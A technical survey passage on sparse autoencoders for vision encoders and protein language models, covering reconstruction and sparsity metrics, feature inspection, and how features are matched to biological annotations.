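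Image encoders output vectors and have no built-in loss for a single image. For CLIP, researchers use zero-shot classification, in which they embed a caption such as "A photo of a tabby cat" for every class and choose the caption closest to the image. DINO has no text encoder, so it needs a separately trained classifier, or probe. These choices affect the numbers a lot. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs, reports a CLIP loss of 6.762 normally and 6.908 when activations are replaced with zeros. The second figure is $\ln 1000$, the loss from guessing at random among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP classifies far better than a loss of 6.762 would indicate. The calculation probably left out the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities before turning them into probabilities, which would explain why the two losses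 differ by only 0.146.

*Prisma* reports that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowers the loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. In the last layer, an SAE trained on CLS tokens recovered 103% of the loss, but the loss fell only from 6.7622 to 6.7578. At another site in that layer, the figure was 136%, because even replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss by only 0.006. Neither result shows that CLIP classified more images correctly.

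Some scores of 100% are also automatic. CLIP's output depends only on the CLS token after the last layer, so replacing the patches at that point can't change the output, and the patch-only SAE for that layer recovers exactly 100%.

Structure predictors output coordinates, which researchers can compare with experimentally determined structures. Image generators are the hardest to evaluate because their training loss measures the error of a single denoising step, and later steps can correct or amplify that error. A direct test would generate images from the same prompt and starting noise, with and without the SAE, and compare their quality and content. Lei and Yao instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0.400 for their SAE on Stable Diffusion XL.

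### Sparsity in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of a CLIP model that represents an image as 49 patches and one CLS token, each a vector of 768 numbers. In their steering study, they found 300 to 700 active features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. In every layer, patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edge. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many from around layers 6 and 7.

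The *Prisma* figures make it possible to check this last pattern against SAEs trained on CLS tokens alone. All of the SAEs in this table use ReLU, and layers count from 0:

| Layer | L0, all positions | L0 on CLS, same SAE | L0 on CLS, CLS-only SAE | Live features, CLS-only SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 935 | 4% |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 687 | 4% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 424 | 29% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 522 | 94% |
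| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 386 | almost 100% |

The number of features active on the CLS token (L0) rises thirtyfold with depth in an SAE trained on all positions, but doesn't rise in SAEs trained only on the CLS token. L0 alone is therefore weak evidence about what the token contains, and the share of live features is better evidence. In early layers, the CLS token contains little information from the image and is probably almost the same vector every time, so a small part of the dictionary covers all images. By the last layers, it holds a summary that differs between images, and nearly the whole dictionary is in use.

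Patches may not be inherently less sparse than words. One explanation Joseph and colleagues consider is that CLIP has only 50 positions, while GPT-2 can have 1,024. At 500 features per position, an image activates 25,000 in total. At the 12 to 74 features per token that they cite, a full-length GPT-2 text activates about 12,000 to 76,000, so the totals per input are similar.

L0 also depends on the sparsity penalty. When Joseph and colleagues raised the penalty at one site in layer 5, L0 fell from 1,841 to 368 and the variance explained fell from 98% to 77%. Their TopK SAEs, with 64 active features, explained 68% to 83% depending on the layer. So CLIP can have a sparse code, but with a worse reconstruction. Joseph and colleagues also report that TopK SAEs with 64 and 128 active features still had polysemantic features, and suggest that vision may need more active features.

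### A worked example: ESM-2-8M

The SAEs of Setlur and colleagues look excellent on both measures of faithfulness. Each has 10,240 features for activations of 320 numbers.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Loss with the SAE | 0.459 | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| Explained variance | 92.0% | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| L0 | 335 | 252 | 727 |
| L0 as a share of the dictionary | 3.3% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
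| L0 divided by 320 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 2.27 |

The loss figures are less impressive than they look. If 100% recovery at layer 6 means the model's normal loss is about 0.434, the SAEs at layers 2 and 4 raised it by about 6%. The losses are also so low that the model could probably see the residues it was predicting. A loss of 0.45 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the correct amino acid, which would be remarkable for such a small model if the residue were hidden.

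The code is sparse relative to the size of the dictionary, though not by every comparison. At layer 4, an average feature is active on one residue in forty, which is few enough to look for what those residues have in common.

The SAE codes are not sparse relative to the 320-number activations they reconstruct. Any vector of 320 numbers can be written exactly as a positive combination of at most 320 features, as long as the dictionary's features point in enough different directions. The SAE at layer 2 uses 335 features and still misses 8% of the variance. At layer 4, listing which 252 of the 10,240 features are active would take about 1,700 bits if all combinations were equally likely, or more than five bits for each number in the activation.

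This also weakens the argument from compressed sensing, which holds only if nearly all the strengths are zero. Even for an ideal dictionary, a unique answer is guaranteed only when the number of active features is at most half the number of dimensions, here 160. All three SAEs exceed this limit, so a different set of features might reproduce the same activation equally well, and good reconstruction can't show which set the model uses.

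L0 is high partly because it counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. At layer 2 the feature strengths add up to 24, an average of 0.07 per active feature, while the centred activation has a typical length of about 5, so most active features contribute very little. When Setlur and colleagues look for geometric patterns, they count a residue as active only if the feature's strength there is in the top fifth of its non-zero values. Their selection procedure probably also contributed to the high L0, because they searched over learning rates, penalties and dictionary sizes for the highest loss recovered, a criterion that does not reward a low L0.

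### Folding with reconstructed activations

ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from the activations of ESM2-3B, a much larger relative of ESM-2-8M. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it still works on reconstructions. ESMFold normally draws on all layers, so they first removed every layer but the last, layer 36, and then replaced that one with its reconstruction. They measured the deviation between the backbones of predicted and experimental structures in ångströms (Å):

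| Input to ESMFold | Mean deviation from experiment |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 Å |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 Å |
| SAE reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 Å |
| No ESM-2 activations | 15.1 Å |

The SAE keeps about 98% of what layer 36 contributes, calculated with the same formula as loss recovered. Parsan and colleagues found that 8 to 32 active features were enough to preserve most of the folding accuracy. Language modelling needed more active features. At layer 18, using fewer than 10 raised the loss by 2.5 to 3.0, which is about the loss from guessing at random among twenty amino acids, and the increase approached zero only above 100. Folding may need less information from each residue because ESMFold also receives the amino-acid sequence and combines information from the whole chain.

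The test set was small and favourable. Parsan and colleagues started with 34 proteins from CASP14, a structure-prediction contest, and kept 17, leaving out long proteins and those on which ESMFold was already wrong by more than 10 Å. The SAE preserved average accuracy, but the predictions with and without it differed from each other by 3.1 Å on average, as much as either differed from experiment. The standard deviation of that difference was 4.4 Å, so the SAE probably changed a few structures a lot.

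### Which figures can be compared

The following table adds results for Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). The other rows come from the studies already discussed.

| Model and SAE | Layer | Dictionary size | L0 | L0 ÷ dimensions | Explained variance | Model's own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
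| CLIP, ReLU | 6 | 49,152 | 1,718 | 2.2 | 98% | 99.9% of zero-shot loss recovered |
| CLIP, TopK | 6 | 49,152 | 64 | 0.08 | 78% | 100.0% of zero-shot loss recovered |
| CLIP, TopK, CLS only | 11 | 49,152 | 64 | 0.08 | 84% | 103.0% of zero-shot loss recovered |
| DINO, ReLU | 6 | 49,152 | 962 | 1.3 | 99% | 100.2% of classifier loss recovered |
| ESM-2-8M, ReLU | 4 | 10,240 | 252 | 0.8 | 92% | 99.3% of residue loss recovered |
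| ESM2-3B with ESMFold | 36 | – | – | – | – | 3.2 Å, against 2.9 Å without the SAE |
| Geneformer, TopK | 0–17 | 4,608 | 32 | 0.03 | 77–85% | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL, TopK | four blocks | 10,240 | 20 | 0.02 | 60% | – |

Values in the last column can't be compared between rows with different tasks. Loss recovered can rank SAEs only if they share a site, model, task and baseline. Otherwise, 99% can correspond to very different reconstruction quality, so reporting the three underlying losses is more informative. Values in ångströms can be compared only between structure predictors tested on the same proteins.

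Explained variance has the same units for every model, but autoencoders with similar scores may not be equally good, because the score also depends on how many directions hold the variance and how the researchers scaled the activations. Reporting how much variance the same number of principal components explains would help. The Stable Diffusion XL score also measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the change that a block makes, while the CLIP and ESM-2 scores measure reconstruction of the whole activation.

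L0, the number of active features, is the most comparable measure, provided that the dictionary size and the number of activation dimensions are reported with it. In this table, the SAEs that explain more than 90% of the variance have roughly as many active features as the activation has dimensions, or more. Those with 20 to 64 active features leave 15% to 40% of the variance unexplained. This trade-off may come from the usual one-pass encoder rather than from the data. Chiaburu and colleagues also tried matching pursuit, a slower method that picks features one at a time, and explained 89% to 99% of the variance in image encoders with only 0.8% of the dictionary active.

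## Inspecting the features of image encoders

Researchers mostly interpret an image encoder's features the same way they do for text, by collecting the images or patches that activate a feature most strongly and describing what these have in common. They can also make a heatmap by shading each patch of an image according to how strongly the feature is active there.

Looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly needs no labels and can turn up features that nobody thought to look for. Its main weakness is that these examples all come from the top of the feature's range. A feature that is most active on dogs' noses could also respond, at a third of the strength, to many unrelated things, and the top examples would not include them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) guarded against this by dividing the range from zero to the maximum into ten equal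 intervals and drawing random examples from each.

A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on the images used to inspect it. Stevens and colleagues searched their DINOv2 dictionary for a feature that represents Brazil and found one that was active on their pictures of Brazil, but its top examples in ImageNet were lamps.

### From curves to countries

InceptionV1 is an older convolutional image classifier, and researchers had already catalogued many of its neurons by hand. Among the best understood were the curve detectors, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation, but some orientations had no detector. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to several of the missing orientations. This is stronger evidence than a set of photographs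 that activate a feature, because the artificial curves differ only in orientation and radius.

Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. In two other SAEs with a higher L1 penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, so the double-curve feature may have been a flaw of the first SAE. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not measure how common they are.

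Features in later layers are more abstract. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features, called PatchSAE, on all positions of a CLIP model. They compared four of the model's twelve layers on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest features responded to the bridge as an object at layer 11 and to its triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and were harder to interpret at layer 2. Some layer-11 features, including one for Christmas and one for teeth, responded to both pictures and written words. For many of the features that were rarely and weakly active, the images that activated them most came from many different classes and had no visible theme.

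Stevens and colleagues inspected features to compare CLIP with DINOv2. One CLIP feature was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. A third responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes. They found no features for countries in DINOv2, and the accident pictures activated several features for narrower visual patterns, such as crumpled metal. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions, which can link pictures that look nothing alike.

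That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few hand-picked features. The two encoders also learned from different images, so captions are not the only difference between them. Stevens and colleagues started from CLIP features and looked for counterparts in DINOv2, so their comparison can only show what DINOv2 lacks.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) treats the encoders more equally by training one shared dictionary on DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from images with captions) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own SAE encoder and decoder, but all three share the same list of features. At each training step, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine the feature strengths, which the decoders use to reconstruct the activations of all three models. Many features were common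 to all three, including colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces in crowds, while some were specific to DINOv2.

The loss favours shared features because it rewards those that help to reconstruct every model's activations. This may contribute to the strong correlation that Thasarathan and colleagues report between how widely models share a feature and how important it is. The features specific to DINOv2 are more informative because they appeared even though the loss favours shared ones.

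### Categories of objects

Some features cover a whole category, and Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured how well these match human categories. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, so that a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each feature, Olson and colleagues took the set $C$ of classes on which it is active and found the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. The feature's coverage is

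$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|},$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. A feature that is active on exactly the whale classes has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on one kind of lamp, the smallest common category includes most of ImageNet, and coverage falls below 1%.

One study trained SAEs on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. Of the 491,520 features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons. A feature active on a single class automatically scores 1, so the clearest evidence comes from features active on several classes. Layer 36 had 90 of these with a coverage of exactly 1, for categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. At layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many dissimilar ones.

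The 479 features are only 0.1% of the total, but the measure probably misses many features that a person would say represent a category, because one stray class can greatly worsen a feature's score. It also can't detect features for colours, styles or countries, which span multiple WordNet categories.

### Adapting CLIP mostly reuses existing features

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study how CLIP changes when it is adapted to a new task. The adaptation method, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs of both its image and text encoders. Accuracy could improve because the adapted model detects new things in the images, or because it connects what it already detected to the right classes.

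To separate the two, Lim and colleagues found the features that were most often active on each class, before and after adaptation. They did this for 11 datasets, five of which appear here:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Features prominent before and after | No longer prominent | Newly prominent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
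| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

The feature counts are averages per class. On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the prominent features barely changed, so most of the gain must come from connecting those features differently to the classes. MaPLe had trained on only half of the flower classes, and accuracy on the other half fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%. This fits the same explanation, since better perception of flowers should have helped with both halves.

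EuroSAT is the clear exception, as more than a third of the features prominent after adaptation had not been prominent before. DTD falls between EuroSAT and the other datasets. EuroSAT's satellite images differ most from ordinary photographs, so adaptation may change perception more when the images are unfamiliar. The method could also underestimate such changes, because Lim and colleagues used one dictionary, trained on the original CLIP with ImageNet photographs, for all 11 comparisons. A concept that only the adapted model represents might have no feature in that dictionary.

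The prominent features affect classification. Replacing layer 11 with the full SAE reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%. Removing each class's top features reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features made little difference.

### Different tasks use different features

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, asked which features of DINOv2 are useful for which tasks. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features, 8 of them active per position, which explained over 88% of the variance. They required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the features more consistent across training runs.

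For each task they used a linear probe on the activations. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector for one output, such as the class "rabbit", then

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot v_i),$$

apart from a constant. A feature's average contribution to that output is therefore its average strength times $w \cdot v_i$. Fel and colleagues ranked the features by this number and inspected the top ones.

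The features used for classification included ones for objects and their parts, as expected. But for several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They disappear when the animal is removed from the image, so they are not background detectors. For the rabbit class, such a feature indicates roughly that the image contains a rabbit, but not at this patch.

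For segmentation, which assigns a label to every part of an image, all of the top 50 features followed the outlines of objects. For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues took the top 100 features and altered the images, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only fine detail. The features fell into three groups according to which changes affected them. One responded to perspective lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and the third to sudden changes in texture, although some features responded to a mixture. DINOv2 was not trained on depth, so it must have learned these cues from flat images alone.

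Classification used more of the dictionary than the other two tasks. This may only reflect the size of the probe, which has 1,000 outputs for ImageNet.

### Why a patch is not like a word

The Elsewhere features conflict with the assumption that each position carries its own readable content. For example, a rabbit determines whether a feature is active on the grass around it, but a heatmap of that feature makes it look as if DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass. A heatmap shows where a feature is active. Finding out what made it active requires changing the image, which Fel and colleagues did by masking parts of it.

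Unlike words, which people chose as units because they mean something, patches come from a grid that cuts an image at arbitrary places, so shifting the image by a few pixels changes every patch. Neighbouring patches also often show parts of the same object. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's activations change smoothly across an image, often with larger changes at the edges of objects, even after they removed the information about position. If a feature is active on fifty patches of one photograph, those patches may therefore amount to little more than one example of it. Partly because of this smoothness, Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are bounded regions of activation space rather than directions.

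Some features encode a patch's position. Three features in the DINOv2 dictionary were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

Some positions don't correspond to any part of the image. The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues used has four registers, which are extra positions added in training to store information about the whole image. Hundreds of features were active only on registers, and those they inspected responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. Only one feature was active exclusively on the CLS token, and it was active there for every image. The CLS token's rarity alone can't explain this difference. It made up one in 261 training positions, so features specific to it would do little to reduce the loss, but registers made up only four in 261.

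At layer 11 of the same CLIP model, with the same settings, Lim and colleagues measured an average of 25 active features per token (L0) for an SAE trained only on CLS tokens and 149 for one trained on all positions. The 149 is almost entirely an average over patch tokens, which outnumber the CLS token by 196 to 1. A CLS-only SAE describes an image with far fewer active features, but it has no heatmaps and can't show where anything is.

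Patch and CLS positions also build up their content differently. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied this in CLIP using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. Most transformer layers contain an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. A cross-layer transcoder predicts each MLP's output from sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones. The predictions for patches came mostly from features of the same layer, while those for the CLS token came from features of many layers.

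Chatzoudis and colleagues then ran CLIP with these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing the outputs for the CLS token in all twelve layers gave an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 80.4% for the original model. Replacing them for the patches instead reduced accuracy to 68.7%. Errors can arise and spread at 49 patch positions, so this drop doesn't mean that a single patch is harder to predict than the CLS token.

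### Information scope

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) developed a test for a feature's "information scope", meaning how much the feature depends on the rest of the image. They cut two overlapping crops from the same image, with the second shifted one patch down and one patch to the right. In a CLIP model with a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. These patches differ only in their surroundings and their positions in the grid. A feature that depends on a patch's own content should be active on the same patches in both crops.

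To measure the change, Ro and colleagues scaled the feature's activity in each crop to add up to one, and then calculated the earth mover's distance. This is the average distance that the activity must travel to turn one map into the other. The contextual dependency score (CDS) of feature $j$ averages this over the five images on which the feature is most active:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)}, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big).$$

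$M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two maps for image $m$, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid, here $13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4$ patches. If all the activity moves to a patch three columns and four rows away, the distance is 5 patches and the score is 0.27.

Most features in CLIP-B/16 had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for this model at 0.14, which corresponds to an average shift of about 2.6 patches. Of its 24,576 features, 7,247 (29%) scored above the boundary. In two larger CLIP models, the shares were 15% and 32%.

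The high-scoring features are active mainly on outlier patches, which have unusually long activation vectors and often lie in plain areas of background. Earlier research had found that these patches lose local detail and store information about the whole image. On CLIP-B/16, the high-scoring group's average activation was 1.7 on ordinary patches and 83.5 on outliers, while the low-scoring group's was 31.5 on ordinary patches and 10.4 on outliers. A patch of empty sky can therefore activate features unrelated to sky, and shifting the crop by one patch can change where those features activate.

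Ro and colleagues next subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patches and trained linear probes on the result. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K (a segmentation dataset), and the error in estimated depth on NYUd (indoor scenes):

| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUd depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
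| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.8% | 25.9% | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | high CDS | 75.5% | 26.0% | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | low CDS | 64.9% | 11.7% | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.7% | 24.9% | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | high CDS | 82.1% | 24.0% | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | low CDS | 82.9% | 15.5% | 0.883 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the low-scoring features, as expected if these describe what is at each patch. Ro and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images. But the low-scoring group is much larger, so removing it should do more damage regardless of what it contains. Removing equally large random groups would have shown how much of the effect is due to size.

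The classification results are better evidence that information about the whole image remains after the local features are gone. In the larger model, accuracy even rose. But what remains includes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the high-scoring features may not fully explain these results.

The score measures whether a feature's activity moves between crops, so it can miss features that depend on the whole image. An Elsewhere feature that is active on the same grass in both crops would get a low score, even though it depends on a rabbit several patches away. A feature for dim lighting that is equally active on every patch would also get a low score. These figures could therefore undercount the features that depend on distant parts of the image.

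### How features form during training

All of these studies inspected fully trained encoders. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features as a small vision transformer learned to classify ImageNet over 300 epochs (passes over the data). They trained separate SAEs with 960 features on the CLS token at different layers and stages of training. To match features across layers or stages, they compared how strongly the features responded to the same 50,000 test images. They also applied the original SAE directly to the other layer or stage, and kept whichever method gave the better match.

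Features became more specific to single classes during training. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as class-specific if it was more than twice as active on its top class as on any other. In their sample, 70 of 825 active features (8%) were class-specific after one epoch, 259 of 959 (27%) after 100 and 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end. The number of features for a small group of related classes rose from 0 to 42.

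Some features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. The largest average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the features from any layer and training stage moved deeper. The deeper layers stabilized first, and the early layers never became as stable.

The rise in class-specific features may be largely due to the training task, since this model was trained on class labels and classifies images from the CLS token. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so its features may develop differently. The matching method also adds some uncertainty, because the best of 960 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost any feature by chance. Järve and colleagues tested one small architecture on two sets of ImageNet classes and did not repeat the training from different random starts.

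## Matching protein features to annotations

A person can recognise a bridge or a dog's nose in the patches that activate an image feature, but even an expert who sees a feature active on a glycine at position 290 of a bacterial protein has to look up what that amino acid does. Researchers therefore score protein features against curated databases of what biologists know about particular parts of particular proteins. The most widely used is Swiss-Prot, whose entries mark binding sites, chemical modifications, domains (parts of a protein that fold or work as a unit) and much else.

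### The InterPLM procedure

Simon and Zou scored their ESM-2-8M features as follows:

1. They ran 5 million protein sequences through the model and trained 20 SAEs per layer with different learning rates and L1 penalties.
2. They rescaled each feature so that its highest value on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1.
3. They turned the Swiss-Prot entries into yes-or-no labels for each residue and kept 433 concepts that were common enough to test.
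4. For each pair of a feature and a concept, they counted the feature as active wherever its strength exceeded a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
5. They calculated precision, recall and F1 at each threshold and kept the threshold with the highest F1.
6. They did this on half of the proteins, then checked on the other half which pairs still had an F1 above 0.5.

Precision counts residues, but recall counts whole annotated regions:

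$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues inside annotated regions}}{\text{all active residues}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated regions with at least one active residue}}{\text{all annotated regions}}$$

Simon and Zou chose this mixture because features are often much more specific than labels. One of their features is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It has perfect precision and is active in all 45 annotated domains in the test set, so its recall is 1 when counted by domain. Its recall is only 0.011 when counted by residue, because each domain is hundreds of residues long.

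For an example with invented numbers, suppose the database marks 50 zinc fingers, each 25 residues long, and a feature is active as follows:

| Threshold | Active residues | Of these, in a zinc finger | Zinc fingers found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 200 | 120 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

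The procedure keeps the threshold of 0.5 and gives the feature an F1 of 0.90. If recall were calculated over residues, it would be 90 out of 1,250 at the same threshold, and F1 would be 0.13.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. Each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the difference in shares is much smaller, at 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The 25% may be too high. Simon and Zou's description of the method suggests that they counted feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matched two concepts would count twice, and elsewhere they put the share of labelled features below 20%.

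The increase from 15 to 143 concepts is better evidence that the SAE separates concepts that neurons mix. The comparison still somewhat favors the SAE, because the best of 10,240 features will usually match a concept better than the best of 320 neurons, and because Simon and Zou chose which SAE to keep by how well its features matched the labels. But chance can't explain the whole result, since no feature matched a concept when they shuffled ESM-2's weights.

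### Features for single protein families

Many features are narrower than the labels they match. A feature that matches "catalytic site", for example, may detect such sites only in some proteins. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found both generic features and features specific to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that family-specific features were most prominent in the early-to-middle layers of ESM-2 and declined in later ones.

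Family detectors are also common in newer models. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts protein structures and answers questions about protein function. Its developers trained an SAE with 16,384 features and compared the features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. Only 13.7% of the live features matched a concept, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the matched features detected a family or domain and were active on only a few residues of each member. The model takes its input from ESMC, another protein language model. An SAE trained on that input had more features that matched a concept, mostly family detectors. Training the model to fold proteins added features for particular sites.

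These features make a match harder to interpret, because members of a family share function, shape and much of their sequence. A feature that is active on the catalytic residues of trypsin and its relatives could represent the reaction's chemistry or just the sequence pattern around those residues. Subtilisin, an unrelated enzyme, evolved the same three catalytic residues independently, so a feature for the chemistry should be active on both. An F1 score computed on trypsin's family alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Testing on the held-out half of the proteins doesn't help much either, because Simon and Zou sampled proteins at random, so close relatives can end up in both halves.

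### Whole proteins and written descriptions

Some labels, such as "involved in DNA repair", apply to a whole protein rather than to a particular residue. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on vectors for both whole proteins and single residues in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of expanding a representation of 480 numbers to about 20,000. Protein-level features can match whole-protein labels directly but, like CLS features in image encoders, they can't show which part of the input is responsible.

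Gujral and colleagues also used a language model to describe features, which can work even where no database label fits. Simon and Zou tested this approach on 1,200 of their features. For each feature, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of about 40 proteins, with the proteins' database entries and the positions where the feature was most active. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict the feature's highest activation on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well its description predicted activation, so at least some unmatched features follow a pattern that a description can capture.

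However, a description that names the right family can score well on this test even if it is wrong about what the feature detects within the protein. This is because Claude also saw the name, family and known functions of each new protein, and it predicted only one number per protein.

### The ESMC dictionary

The largest project of this kind uses ESMC, a model with 6 billion parameters. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, trained it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and released it in May 2026 with a preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the main SAE takes its input from layer 60, about three quarters of the way through the model. It is a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on each residue. A pipeline of language-model agents compared the features with protein databases and described each feature. Biohub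 has used the features to organise an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, group the pipeline's descriptions into categories, the largest of which are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984), domains (2,254) and membrane association (1,938). Another 1,189 features are described as relating to catalytic function. The categories cover the whole dictionary, whereas Swiss-Prot labels matched under a fifth of Simon and Zou's features. This is mostly because the pipeline describes every feature, including those without a clear meaning, while an F1 threshold can reject features. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* refers to about 16,000 interpretable features, but that is the size of the dictionary, not the number that passed a test.

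Hu and colleagues tested whether the features carry information about enzymes. They took 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes, represented each by its 64 strongest features and trained a linear classifier on most of them. It assigned 78.9% of the remaining 974 enzymes to the right class, compared with 57.3% for a classifier that used three-letter pieces of the sequence. BLASTp, a standard tool that finds the most similar known sequence, got 80.5%. A version of the feature-based classifier that also used the strengths of the features reached 85.6%. BLASTp found no match for 123 of the 974 enzymes. For 62.1% of these, the feature-based classifier ranked the right class among its top five.

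These results show that the features together contain a lot of information about enzyme function, but the results are weak evidence that the individual descriptions are accurate. The most informative feature for hydrolases, which split molecules using water, had a mutual information of 0.025 with membership of that class. Given the share of hydrolases in the benchmark, that is at most about 5% of the information needed to tell them from other enzymes. The feature's description mentions the catalytic residues of one fold, so it probably responds to one group of hydrolases among many.

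Biohub also released SAEs with between 8,192 and 131,072 features. According to its overview, a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. If a database has only the label "metal binding", all three of these features would match it, so a larger dictionary can have many more matched features without covering any more concepts.

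### Structure predictors and pairs of residues

Structure predictors such as AlphaFold3 and the openly available Boltz models keep an activation vector for each residue, as a language model does, and another for each pair of residues, which helps determine how the two lie relative to each other. A protein of 300 residues has 300 residue vectors and 90,000 pair vectors. An ordinary SAE on the pair vectors would return 90,000 lists of active features, but databases mostly label residues, not pairs.

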